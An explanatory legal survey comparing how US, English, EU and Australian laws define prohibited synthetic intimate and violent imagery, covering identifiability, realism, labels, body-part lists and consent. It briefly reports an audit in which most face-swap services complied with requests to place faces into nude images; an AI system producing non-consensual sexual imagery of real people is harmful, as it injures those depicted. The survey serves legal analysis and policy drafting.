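# How laws on synthetic sexual and violent imagery define the prohibited output

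## What these laws regulate and how to read one

Laws on synthetic sexual and violent imagery govern pictures, video and sometimes audio that software has made or altered to show nudity, sexual activity, the sexual abuse of children or extreme violence. Many are new. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for US legislators. In February 2026 creating such an image became an offence in England and Wales. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the timing to the controversy over users of the social network X making sexualised pictures of real people with its AI tool, Grok. The European Union has banned certain image-generating systems since 2 December 2026, according to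 the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Some older statutes also apply, such as the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers photorealistic AI images through the term "pseudo-photograph", a computer-made image that appears to be a photograph.

Only some of these laws require the image to depict a real, identifiable person. Some punish making an image, others punish only publishing it, and a few extend to the company that supplied the software. What a law covers depends largely on a few defined terms, which are easier to apply with some knowledge of how the images are made.

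### How a synthetic image comes about

An image generator is a model, a large file of numbers called weights that its developer has set by training on many pictures. The user supplies a prompt, which may be text or a source picture, and the system returns an output. With a text prompt alone, the model composes the whole picture, so a person shown in it may not exist. Most current generators compose pictures by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until an image appears.

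Editing starts from a photograph of a real person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical survey from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, describes the main techniques. A face swap puts one person's face into a picture or video of another. Inpainting replaces a chosen region of a picture with new content, and is now a standard feature of photo editors. Style transfer re-renders the entire picture in a different look. All of these have ordinary uses, but a nudification tool applies them to a picture of a clothed person to produce a fake nude or sexual image. The starting material matters a good deal legally, because a face swap or an inpainted photograph may carry over a real person's likeness from the original, while it can be uncertain whether an image generated from a text prompt shows anyone in particular.

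A user can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the output the user wants. A popular form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small add-on file that adjusts a limited set of weights. People can train such a file on home equipment with a few images and share it separately from the model. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 variants on public hosting platforms, all capable of producing non-consensual images of individuals. They also point out that any law aimed at "the tool" faces a difficulty, because a general inpainting model and an add-on trained on one person's face may each be harmless alone and produce the prohibited image only when combined.

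How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on who runs it. On a hosted service, the user works through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the operator can read prompts, refuse them, filter outputs and close accounts. Anybody can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Its developer may ask for contact details and agreement to terms of use before the download, but cannot enforce those terms afterwards. Operators of hosted services may not use the controls they have. In an audit that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70% complied.

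Synthetic sexual images have also become much easier to make. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace a supply chain from training datasets through models to interfaces. The face-swap models of the 2010s required technical skill and gave uneven results. Today a user with no technical knowledge can upload a yearbook photograph to a nudification app and have a fake nude within minutes.

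### Three families of material

Synthetic intimate images of adults have drawn the most new legislation. They show an identifiable adult nude or in sexual activity, and the laws address the harm to that person. Ding and colleagues list psychological, physical, financial and reputational damage, and add that people withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. Women and girls are the main targets. Celebrities once made up nearly all targets, but in one study of the forum 4chan, cited by Mai and colleagues, private individuals accounted for 55.8%, against 4.7% in earlier research. One forum is a narrow sample, though the increase is consistent with what the apps make possible. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added the new ban to the EU's AI Act, classes the material as sexual violence and abuse.

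Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children as a given law defines it, and laws differ on whether a real child must be involved. This difference reflects two accounts of the harm. The first is that an image victimises a survivor again if it depicts a real child or comes from a model trained on abuse imagery. Where no real child appears, legislators rely on a second, wider danger, which the same EU preamble describes as "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children". A lawmaker who accepts only the first account has less reason to prohibit an image that depicts no real child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks such material, reported a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025, though a percentage that large implies a very small starting figure.

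Violent or extreme imagery is the least settled family. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives a current example, a ban on possessing or publishing pornography that portrays strangulation or suffocation. The factsheet links the Act to a goal of halving violence against women and girls within a decade. The ban is therefore concerned more with violence outside the images than with the people depicted, though the factsheet cites no evidence that prohibiting such images reduces violence. The Act also covers the other two families, with measures against AI models optimised to produce CSAM and against nudification tools.

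### The request, the image and the tool

Liability can attach to the request for an image, to the image itself, or to the tool that makes it.

In English law, asking for a fake intimate image can be an offence even if nobody produces it. Under section 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits an offence by intentionally requesting such an image of an adult who does not consent to the request, unless the requester reasonably believes that the adult consents. The recipient of the request can be anywhere in the world, and an open request to an online group counts as much as a private commission.

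Offences that concern the image itself cover creating, possessing or distributing it, and countries differ in which of these they punish. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication and threats to publish, but not creation or possession. South Korea punishes both creation and possession, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie's (2026) comparison of countries for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Creating a sexually explicit deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, even if the maker never shares it, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three.

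Liability for an image-generating tool does not depend on any particular picture. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". English law also punishes possession of manuals for producing CSAM, including with AI, but has no equivalent offence for manuals on making intimate images of adults.

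### Taking a provision apart

Almost any criminal provision in this field breaks down into the material it defines, the conduct it prohibits, the mental element, the exceptions and the penalty. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the English offence of creating a "purported intimate image", is short enough to illustrate these parts. In the statute, A is the accused and B is the person depicted.

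| Part | Section 66E |
|---|---|
| Material | An image that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of B but is not, or is not only, that; appears to be of an adult; and appears to show B in an intimate state |
| Conduct | Creating the image, where B does not consent to its creation |
| Mental element | A creates it intentionally and does not reasonably believe that B consents |
| Exceptions | A proves a reasonable excuse |
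| Sanction | Imprisonment up to the maximum for summary offences, a fine, or both |

Each row needs to be checked against the full law, because the operative words are often in another provision. Section 66E takes its definition of "intimate state" from section 66D, which concerns the sharing of intimate images. Section 66G sets the test for whether someone appears to be an adult, which depends on the impression, or the predominant impression, that the image conveys. It also widens "image" to include stored data that software can convert into an image.

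Modifying an existing photograph of B does not count as creating an image if the result shows nothing intimate, and no person, that the original did not already show. Brightening an intimate photograph is therefore outside the offence. Because this rule limits what counts as creating, the prosecution in principle has to prove that the image falls outside it, whereas the statute expressly requires the accused to prove a reasonable excuse. Anyone drafting a law of this kind has to decide whether each exemption should limit the definition of the offence or be a defence that the accused must prove.

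A provision's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Section 66E does not require that A meant to humiliate B, cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Bailie identifies this as part of a wider movement towards offences based on consent, in which the prosecutor need not prove a motive. By contrast, the US federal offence, where it concerns an adult, requires knowing publication and either an intention to cause harm or actual harm.

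Exceptions may also be outside the provision. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or synthetic intimate images. Mai and colleagues reported that this defence was not yet in operation as of November 2026.

The penalty also takes some effort to find. Only magistrates' courts, the lower criminal courts, can try a summary offence. The maximum sentence is currently six months, and will rise to 51 weeks for offences committed after another statutory provision comes into force. Prosecutors must start the case within three years of the offence and within six months of having sufficient evidence. On conviction, the law treats the image and anything containing it as used for the crime, so the court can take away the computer or phone.

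### Four kinds of legal instrument and who enforces them

Suppose someone uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it on a social network. Depending on the country, four people or bodies may have a role.

The police and a public prosecutor handle the criminal offence. In the United States, the government must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act for publishing a fake of an adult can lead to two years in prison.

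The colleague may have a civil claim, which the injured person brings and pays for, usually to obtain money or a court order. Since 2022, US federal law has let people sue those who disclose intimate images of them. Congress did not mention digitally made images when it created that right, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the right covers such images. Other countries offer compensation or orders to remove the material.

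The app itself may breach a product ban, which controls what companies may put on the market. The main example is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office alone generally supervises a system when the same company or group also built its underlying general-purpose model. National market-surveillance authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a penalty does not rule out criminal prosecution, but if the penalty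 is itself criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

Finally, the social network has platform duties, which govern how a service handles material its users post. A regulator enforces these duties against the company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours and treats a failure as an unfair or deceptive business practice. In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a 48-hour limit there too.

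### The order of the questions

Someone assessing a particular image has to establish what it is before asking who is legally responsible for it. The first questions are whether the image shows a real adult and how lifelike it must be, then whether it is intimate and how consent or purpose matters. Images of children come next and are treated separately, because consent is irrelevant and, in some countries, so is whether the child exists. Violent imagery and other fakes of real people follow. The questions about responsibility are what the user did, whether the maker or supplier of the tool is liable, and how to judge a provider's safeguards when users have bypassed them. Removal, investigation and the reach of these laws across borders come last.

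## Deciding whether an image shows a real adult, and how lifelike it must be

Laws on synthetic intimate images of adults protect real people, so the first step is to establish whether the image shows a particular one. Most of these laws also require the image to be realistic, but they differ in how realistic it must be.

### Identifying the person

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) protects an "identifiable individual", who must appear at least partly in the depiction and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" must appear in connection with it. The definition gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a picture that crops out the face can still qualify. It does not specify who must be able to recognise the person. The birthmark example suggests that recognition by a partner or friend is enough, since a stranger would not know whose birthmark it was. That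 reading helps private individuals, whom few strangers would recognise.

Identification is harder when an image names someone it doesn't resemble, such as a nude of an anonymous body posted with a colleague's full name in the caption. A name is not obviously a "distinguishing characteristic", because the examples in the Act are physical. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, would also accept identification from "information displayed in connection with" the image, which seems to include a caption.

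Section 66E, the English creation offence, does not list identifying features. It requires what appears to be a photograph or film "of the person", which combines identity and realism in one test. Elsewhere in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, an "image of a person" can include an image of an imaginary person. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes an exception to that rule for section 66E, so the offence does not cover images of invented adults.

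The EU ban in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, uses the phrase "identifiable natural person", which means a human being rather than a company. Recital 12, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation, confirms that the ban does not affect nude material showing no identifiable person. The recital does not list identifying features, so it does not directly resolve the caption problem. The ban applies to AI systems and their use, so a single picture matters mainly as evidence of what a system generates or what a deployer used it for.

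Two Australian states use a different concept, the "simulated person". South Australia adopted it because its older offences covered edited images of real people, and, as a speaker told the South Australian Parliament (2025), it was not clear that they also covered simulated depictions. The South Australian Parliament's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) covers content generated wholly by AI or created solely with digital technology. It excludes content incorporating an image that the older part of the statute covers. A face swap made from a photograph may therefore fall under the older offences, while a picture generated from a prompt may fall under the new ones.

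The new South Australian offences apply to images that "closely resemble, or purport to be a real person", in the words of Inside State Government's *Nation-leading new SA laws get real on AI deep fakes*. They took effect on 3 November 2025, according to both that article and The Lawyer Mag's *SA laws against AI-made violent, sexually degrading deepfakes take effect*.

The New South Wales Legislature's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* introduced a similar pair of alternatives. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Deepfake Image and Audio-Based Intimate Image Offences in New South Wales* explains that the image may either purport to be a genuine depiction of a specific person or resemble that person so closely that a reasonable person could identify them. When the NSW Government announced the reform, it mentioned only deepfakes "designed to be a genuine depiction of a real,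 identifiable person". The resemblance test goes further because it does not depend on how the maker presents the image.

The person must also be an adult, but the US and English laws define this differently. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the person's real age and treats anyone under 18 as a minor. Section 66E uses the age the image conveys. If a fake makes a real 17-year-old look 25, the US offence for minors applies, with its own requirements about purpose, while in England the adult offence can apply. If a fake makes a real 30-year-old look like a child, section 66E does not cover it, and the relevant law is the one on child sexual abuse material.

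### How realistic the image must be

The United States sets the highest threshold for realism. The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual created with software, AI or other technological means, including by altering an authentic picture. The depiction must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole.

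The "reasonable person" is an ordinary viewer, so it should not matter that a forensic analyst could detect the fake. Because the picture is viewed "as a whole", one badly drawn finger should not exclude it from the definition, though an obvious defect might. The picture is compared with an authentic picture of the same person, so a flawless image of a different face would fail the test even with the victim's name attached.

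In England and Wales, the image must appear "to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person". This test is probably easier to satisfy, because a picture can look like a photograph at first sight and still have flaws that a reasonable viewer would notice. The words "or to include" extend it to composites in which only part of the picture looks photographic. The English offence of sharing intimate images, in section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, similarly covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a revised definition for that offence, under which computer-made images count if they appear to be a photograph or film, but the revision did not take effect when the Act became law.

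The EU ban covers "realistic" material, which Recital 12 explains as showing the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The surrounding context need not be realistic, and the depiction need not fully match the person's voice or appearance, so it is no defence that the body shown is not the victim's. The recital excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body".

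The American, EU and English tests apply differently to a photorealistic nude of a well-known actor standing on Mars without a spacesuit. No reasonable person would take the whole picture for an authentic one, so it probably falls outside the American definition. The EU test depends only on whether the actor looks real, so the setting doesn't matter. In England the offence probably applies, because the picture arguably appears to include a photograph of the actor.

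A photograph of a real face on a crudely drawn naked body is harder to classify. The American test excludes it. In England, the face satisfies the words "to include", but a court would still have to decide whether the drawing appears to show the person in an intimate state. The EU recital's definition lists "face, voice or their body" as alternatives, which favours including the picture, but the recital also excludes cartoonish bodies. The exclusion probably prevails because it is more specific.

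### Five outputs under each test

The table assumes that each output is sexual in the sense the law requires, that the person shown has not consented, and that any other elements of the offence are present. The entries are interpretations of the statutes' wording, not court rulings.

| Output | United States (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | England and Wales (section 66E) | European Union (AI Act ban) | New South Wales and South Australia |
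|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing fake | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Same fake with a visible "AI-generated" label | Unsettled | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered, through resemblance |
| Stylised cartoon of a named person | Not covered | Not covered, unless part of it looks like a photograph of the person | Not covered | Uncertain |
| Lookalike with no name attached | Covered if the likeness identifies a real person and the publisher knows it | Covered if the maker intended to depict that person | Covered if the person is identifiable | Covered if the resemblance is close enough |
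| Audio clip alone | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The Australian tests differ most from the others in how they apply to cartoons. A good caricature does not purport to be genuine, but it is meant to be recognisable. It is debatable whether it resembles its subject "so closely" that the New South Wales definition applies. A court could hold that the words require a close physical likeness, which a drawing with exaggerated features lacks, or it could give more weight to the second half of the phrase, about whether a reasonable person could identify the subject. Other parts of the definition may protect some cartoons. Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia's *What are Deepfake Sexual Images?* quotes a requirement that a reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances.

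When an image resembles a real person but doesn't name them, much depends on how it was made. If a user uploaded photographs of a neighbour, the likeness identifies the neighbour, and leaving out the name changes little. A model can also produce a stranger's face by chance from a prompt that describes nobody in particular. The American offence requires "knowingly" publishing a forgery of an identifiable individual, and section 66E requires intentionally creating an image of "another person". Both are hard to prove against someone who did not know the other person existed. Recital 12 similarly states that the EU ban on use does not cover accidental generation.

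The prompt and any source pictures are important evidence of whom the user meant to depict. A publisher who later learns that the face belongs to a real person is in a weaker legal position if they publish the image again.

The laws differ more clearly on audio. The American definition covers only visual depictions, and the DEFIANCE Act bill would keep that limit. Section 66E defines a film as "a moving image", so that offence doesn't cover a cloned voice on its own either. The EU ban expressly lists audio, and its realism test includes the voice. New South Wales covers sexually explicit audio, whether real, altered or simulated. South Australia includes audio in "artificially generated content", but part of its definition of an "invasive" depiction concerns visible nudity. An audio clip would have to qualify under another part, such as the one covering a simulated person "performing a private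 act", according to the South Australian Parliament's text.

### Whether a label changes the answer

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no provision on labels. A defendant could argue that the words "AI-generated" across a picture are part of the picture as a whole, and that no reasonable person who read them would think it authentic. A prosecutor could reply that the test compares one depiction with another, and that the figure itself looks no different from one in a photograph. The prosecutor could add that the label does not reliably distinguish the two, because anyone can put a false "AI-generated" label on a real photograph.

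The defendant's argument is strongest when the label is inside the picture, because a hashtag or a line in the accompanying post is not part of the "visual depiction". The harm requirement gives the prosecutor some support, because psychological harm is enough and a labelled fake can cause it. But harm is a separate element of the offence and cannot widen the definition of a forgery. American courts also traditionally resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The point is unsettled, so relying on a label to make publication lawful is risky.

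Platforms may still have to remove a labelled image even if publishing it is not a crime. The Act's removal duty refers to an "intimate visual depiction", a broader term than "digital forgery", and does not itself require the image to be indistinguishable from an authentic one.

Labels matter less under the other laws. Section 66E punishes creation, so a label that the maker adds afterwards comes too late to prevent the offence. The maker has a stronger argument if the software labels the picture as it generates it, but the definition already covers images that are not genuine photographs. In New South Wales, a label could show that an image does not purport to be genuine, but the resemblance alternative would still apply.

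In the EU, a label resembles the "context" to be disregarded under recital 12, although the recital does not mention labels. Another reason to ignore labels is that the AI Act separately requires providers of generative systems to mark their outputs as AI-generated. If marking made an image unrealistic, a provider could escape the ban by meeting that requirement.

For American civil claims, the DEFIANCE Act bill would define an "intimate digital forgery" by the same indistinguishability test, with an added clause headed "Labels, disclosure, and context". Under that clause, an image that fits the definition counts as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or the setting "states or implies" that it is not authentic. The bill's findings justify this by stating that labels do not mitigate the harm.

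The clause is slightly circular. It applies only to an image that already meets the definition, so a defendant might argue that a labelled image never does. That reading would give the clause no effect, and courts normally avoid such readings. The sensible approach is to judge the image as if it had no label. The words "context or setting" also cover a fake posted on a website that advertises all its content as fake.

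Even if passed, the bill would not settle the criminal question, because it amends the 2022 law on civil claims and does not change the offences in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A criminal defendant might even cite it to argue that Congress chose to write a clause on labels for lawsuits but not for prosecutions. A prosecutor could answer that the clause only confirms what the phrase the two laws share already meant.

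The bill would also settle whether the 2022 law covers digital forgeries. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has not settled this, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The Act's separate offences for real and forged images suggest that the 2022 law covers only real ones, but the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the same term that the 2022 law uses.

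As of early December 2026, the DEFIANCE Act is not law. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026) reported on 17 November that it has stalled in the House of Representatives. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' positions, lists no House vote. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, says on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before its December break. The previous version of the bill stalled in the House in 2024.

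### Choosing between a strict test and a loose one

A strict realism test leaves out fakes that are crude but still humiliating. If pupils paste a classmate's face onto a badly matched nude body and send it round the school, the classmate may be humiliated even if nobody believes the picture is real. The American definition probably does not cover that picture. A strict test can also give makers a reason to leave in an obvious flaw. Better software makes accidental flaws less common, but does not reduce the number of fakes that are deliberately crude.

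A loose test covers the classmate's case but can also apply to a cartoonist who draws a minister naked, or a painter working from memory. The free-speech argument for a strict test is that viewers understand such works as comment or invention and are not deceived by them. A realism requirement keeps these works outside the criminal law without requiring a judgment about their fairness or artistic merit. In Recital 14, the EU legislature accepts that its ban interferes with freedom of expression but justifies it as "closely tailored", partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Fight for the Future similarly credits the DEFIANCE Act's specificity with protecting online speech.

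Victims' advocates reply that the injury does not depend on deception. The support charity SWGfL tells victims that the abuse is no less significant because the content is "not real". Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* reports campaigners' view that the existence of such images is enough to make people feel vulnerable and violated. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, has lobbied Congress on the same basis. This evidence is testimony and advocacy, and the findings in the DEFIANCE Act cite no study for the claim about labels. The claim is still plausible, because people can use a picture to mock or threaten someone without believing it is genuine.

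But the victims' argument is hard to limit to lifelike images. If the violation lies in being depicted sexually against one's will, a pencil drawing can violate someone too, and perhaps so can a passage in a novel. Defenders of the argument can answer that other parts of an offence should protect legitimate work. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish publication when the subject depicted is a matter of public concern, and section 66E has a defence of reasonable excuse. But these protections are less predictable than a realism test. An artist can see whether a drawing looks like a photograph, but cannot know in advance what a jury will consider a matter of public concern. In England, the accused also has to prove the excuse.

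Uncertainty also affects platforms. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, both fear that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules will suppress lawful speech. They object to the lack of safeguards against false reports, not to the realism test, but a vaguer definition would make it harder for platforms to decide correctly in a hurry.

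Whether a label matters is a separate question from whether cartoons are covered. A law can require the person to look real and still disregard any label, as the DEFIANCE Act would. It can also disregard an absurd setting, as the EU recital does. Doing both would address most of the victims' concerns and restrict satire little, because a cartoonist does not need a photorealistic nude of a real person. It would still not cover the classmate's badly matched collage. A drafter who wants to cover it could borrow the resemblance test from New South Wales, but should then add an express exception for satire and art, since the realism requirement would no longer protect them.

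## Deciding whether the image is intimate, and whether consent or purpose matters

These laws cover a lifelike picture of a real adult only if it is also intimate. Legislatures define intimacy mainly by listing body parts and acts, and their lists differ most in how they treat pictures of partly dressed people. An intimate picture can still be lawful if the person shown agreed to it, and its legality sometimes also depends on motive or harm.

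### Which body parts and acts count

The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from the 2022 federal law on civil claims, as the Congressional Research Service explains. English law uses the "intimate state" test in section 66D. The operative text of the EU ban refers only to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". The list of parts appears only in Recital 12 of the preamble, as Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, acknowledged to the news site Eunews. A recital does not bind courts as an article does, so the limits of the European list are less certain.

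The last four rows of the table apply the wording to particular cases and are interpretations, not court rulings.

| | United States (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | England and Wales (section 66D) | European Union (AI Act ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genital area | Uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus | Exposed genitals | Genitals, pubic area or anus |
| Buttocks | Not listed | Exposed buttocks | Exposed buttocks |
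| Breasts | Uncovered female nipple, after puberty | Exposed breasts | Exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae |
| Acts | Sexually explicit conduct; sexual fluids on or from the person's body | Sexual acts; anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual; using the toilet and related personal care | Sexually explicit activity |
| Opaque underwear | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
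| Opaque swimwear | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Transparent clothing | Unsettled | Covered if genitals, buttocks or breasts are visible | Probably covered if intimate parts are visible |
| Sexualised pose, fully dressed | Usually not covered | Covered if a reasonable person would consider it sexual | Covered only if it amounts to sexually explicit activity |

English law has the broadest definition for images of people in underwear. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, mentions AI pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. Section 66D treats genitals, buttocks and breasts as exposed when only underwear covers them, so pictures like these would meet the English definition. Recital 12 excludes partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts, and the American list requires the parts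 to be uncovered, so neither would normally apply to a picture of someone in opaque lingerie.

A fake image of a colleague standing in a bikini is probably outside section 66D's definition of an intimate image, unless the pose is sexual or the fabric is transparent. A bikini covers about as much as underwear, but the section mentions only underwear. Its separate rule for body parts obscured by something else, such as a hand or a digital blur, does not extend to clothes the person is wearing. The distinction between swimwear and underwear makes some sense for real photographs, because people choose to wear swimwear in public, but less for a synthetic picture, because the colleague made no such choice.

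The UK Parliament expressly included body parts visible "through wet or otherwise transparent clothing". Recital 12 does not mention transparent clothing, but its test is whether intimate parts are "revealed", and a sheer garment reveals them. The American word "uncovered" is harder for a prosecutor to apply to sheer clothing, which still covers the body.

Whether a sexualised pose without nudity counts as intimate depends on a law's more general wording. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, restates the English test as including a person "doing a thing" that a reasonable person would consider sexual. This can cover someone fully dressed, though the maker of an image cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider sexual. The American definition of "sexually explicit conduct" includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area.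 Federal courts have sometimes applied that phrase to clothed subjects in cases about child abuse imagery, so a prosecutor could try the same argument for images of adults.

A man's bare chest is probably outside all three definitions. The American and EU lists specify female breasts or nipples. In England, the Court of Appeal held that "breasts" in the older voyeurism offence did not include the exposed male chest, according to a case summary, LCCSA's *[2008] EWCA Crim 1174* (2008). Section 66D of the same Act also uses the word "breasts", so it probably excludes the male chest too.

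Lists of body parts also reflect cultural assumptions about what is intimate. Soares quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin as saying that some may experience AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs as a serious violation of privacy. None of the three definitions covers such an image. A drafter could extend the definition to cover it, as Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 does for people who consistently wear religious or cultural attire in public.

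Guidelines on the ban may make the EU position clearer. A draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### Editing an existing picture

Many ordinary tools can edit a nude photograph without making it more revealing. Under Article 5(1b) of the AI Act, an edit therefore counts as "manipulation" only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the nature of the sexual activity shown.

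Brightening the nude photograph is normally outside the ban, and Recital 12 gives changes to brightness and contrast as examples of such edits. The result could differ if the original was so dark that it hid her body. Brightening it would then expose more of her body, and the article's wording should prevail over a general example in the preamble.

The ban also doesn't cover changing the background, even to her office. That edit might humiliate her more than the original image did, but the only criteria are exposure and sexual activity.

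Removing her bra from the underwear photograph counts because it makes an intimate part more visible. Removing a blur added over her breasts should count for the same reason. Removing a coat to show a dress does not count, because no intimate part becomes more visible.

Changing one sexual act into another counts as an alteration because it changes the nature of the depicted activity. The main prohibition covers adding a sexual act to a photograph that showed none, because the system has generated a realistic image of the person engaged in sexual activity. This case fits the wording on alteration slightly awkwardly, since there was no "depicted" activity to alter.

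The rule fits face swaps badly. Putting a colleague's face on the performer in a pornographic video is better read as generating new intimate material of the colleague, who was not in the original, and Article 5(1b) limits only the word "manipulation". But a provider could argue that the edit is exempt because the bodies are no more exposed than before and the act is the same. The English creation offence avoids this problem because its exemption for modified photographs does not apply when the edit introduces a new person. A drafter copying the European rule should add similar words.

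### A category the lists missed

In 2026 the UK Parliament created an offence for images that the "intimate state" test did not cover. A minister told the House of Lords that these images show semen deposited on another image, often a photograph of a woman, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The minister called the behaviour degrading and misogynistic, and credited Baroness Owen with persuading the government to criminalise it.

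The woman in the original photograph may be fully dressed and doing nothing sexual. The test in section 66D depends on her body and her actions, so even its broad reference to "doing a thing" does not cover a sexual act that someone else performs on her photograph.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a "semen-defaced image" in a new section 66AA. The photograph or film must show, or appear to show, a person, and it must have, or appear to have, semen "on it or in its immediate vicinity". A photograph of such a photograph also counts, as does a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. Because the definition includes what appears to be semen, a prosecutor need not prove what the substance was.

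The offence covers only sharing without consent. In late July 2026 the official text still listed it as not yet in force. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), which assesses the bill against human rights law, describes the behaviour and harm as different from those involved in sharing intimate images but similarly serious. The two basic offences therefore have the same maximum sentence.

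American law treats similar material differently because its list of intimate content includes sexual fluids on any part of the person's body. That wording fits a generated picture of the fluid on the person, but fits a defaced print less well because the fluid is on the paper.

Adding a category this way makes clear what is prohibited, but the law won't cover the next form of abuse until Parliament acts again. A general ban on "sexualised" images would cover new forms sooner, but would make it harder to tell lawful pictures from unlawful ones.

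### What counts as consent

The EU has the most demanding standard. Under its ban, consent must be explicit, unambiguous and specific to the particular image or edit, and the person must give it freely, knowing what they are agreeing to. The European Parliament's earlier version required only "that person's consent", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had called for a precise definition to distinguish consensual material clearly from abuse. The final wording largely meets that demand.

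In England and Wales, general consent to creating an image is enough if it covers the particular act. A reasonable belief in consent is also enough. For the newer sharing offences, a court assessing that belief must consider all the circumstances, including any steps the accused took to find out whether the person consented.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by a person free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. For a digital forgery of an adult, the relevant consent is to publication, so someone who let a partner make a fake nude for private use has not authorised the partner to post it.

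The Act has no express defence of reasonable belief, but it does require the accused to publish "knowingly". The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not define this word. A defendant who honestly misunderstood the person's wishes could argue that "knowingly" applies to the absence of consent. A prosecutor could reply that it applies only to the act of publishing and the nature of the image.

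Suppose a model signs a release allowing a studio to make and publish synthetic nudes of her for a year. In England, the release probably counts as consent to every image within its terms. In the United States, it probably authorises publication if she signed freely and the studio did not mislead her. In the EU, a release for a defined set of images might be specific enough, but blanket permission probably is not. A studio working in all three places should ask her to approve each image or clearly described set of images.

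Broad consent is convenient for performers and studios that work together regularly. It is riskier with generative systems, because one permission can lead to thousands of images the person never imagined. The European standard deals better with that risk, but people who are asked repeatedly can start approving requests out of habit.

### How consent could be proved to a provider

Under Recital 12, a provider whose system is intended to make this material should distribute the system in a way that lets users reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The recital requires compliance with EU data protection law but does not prescribe a method.

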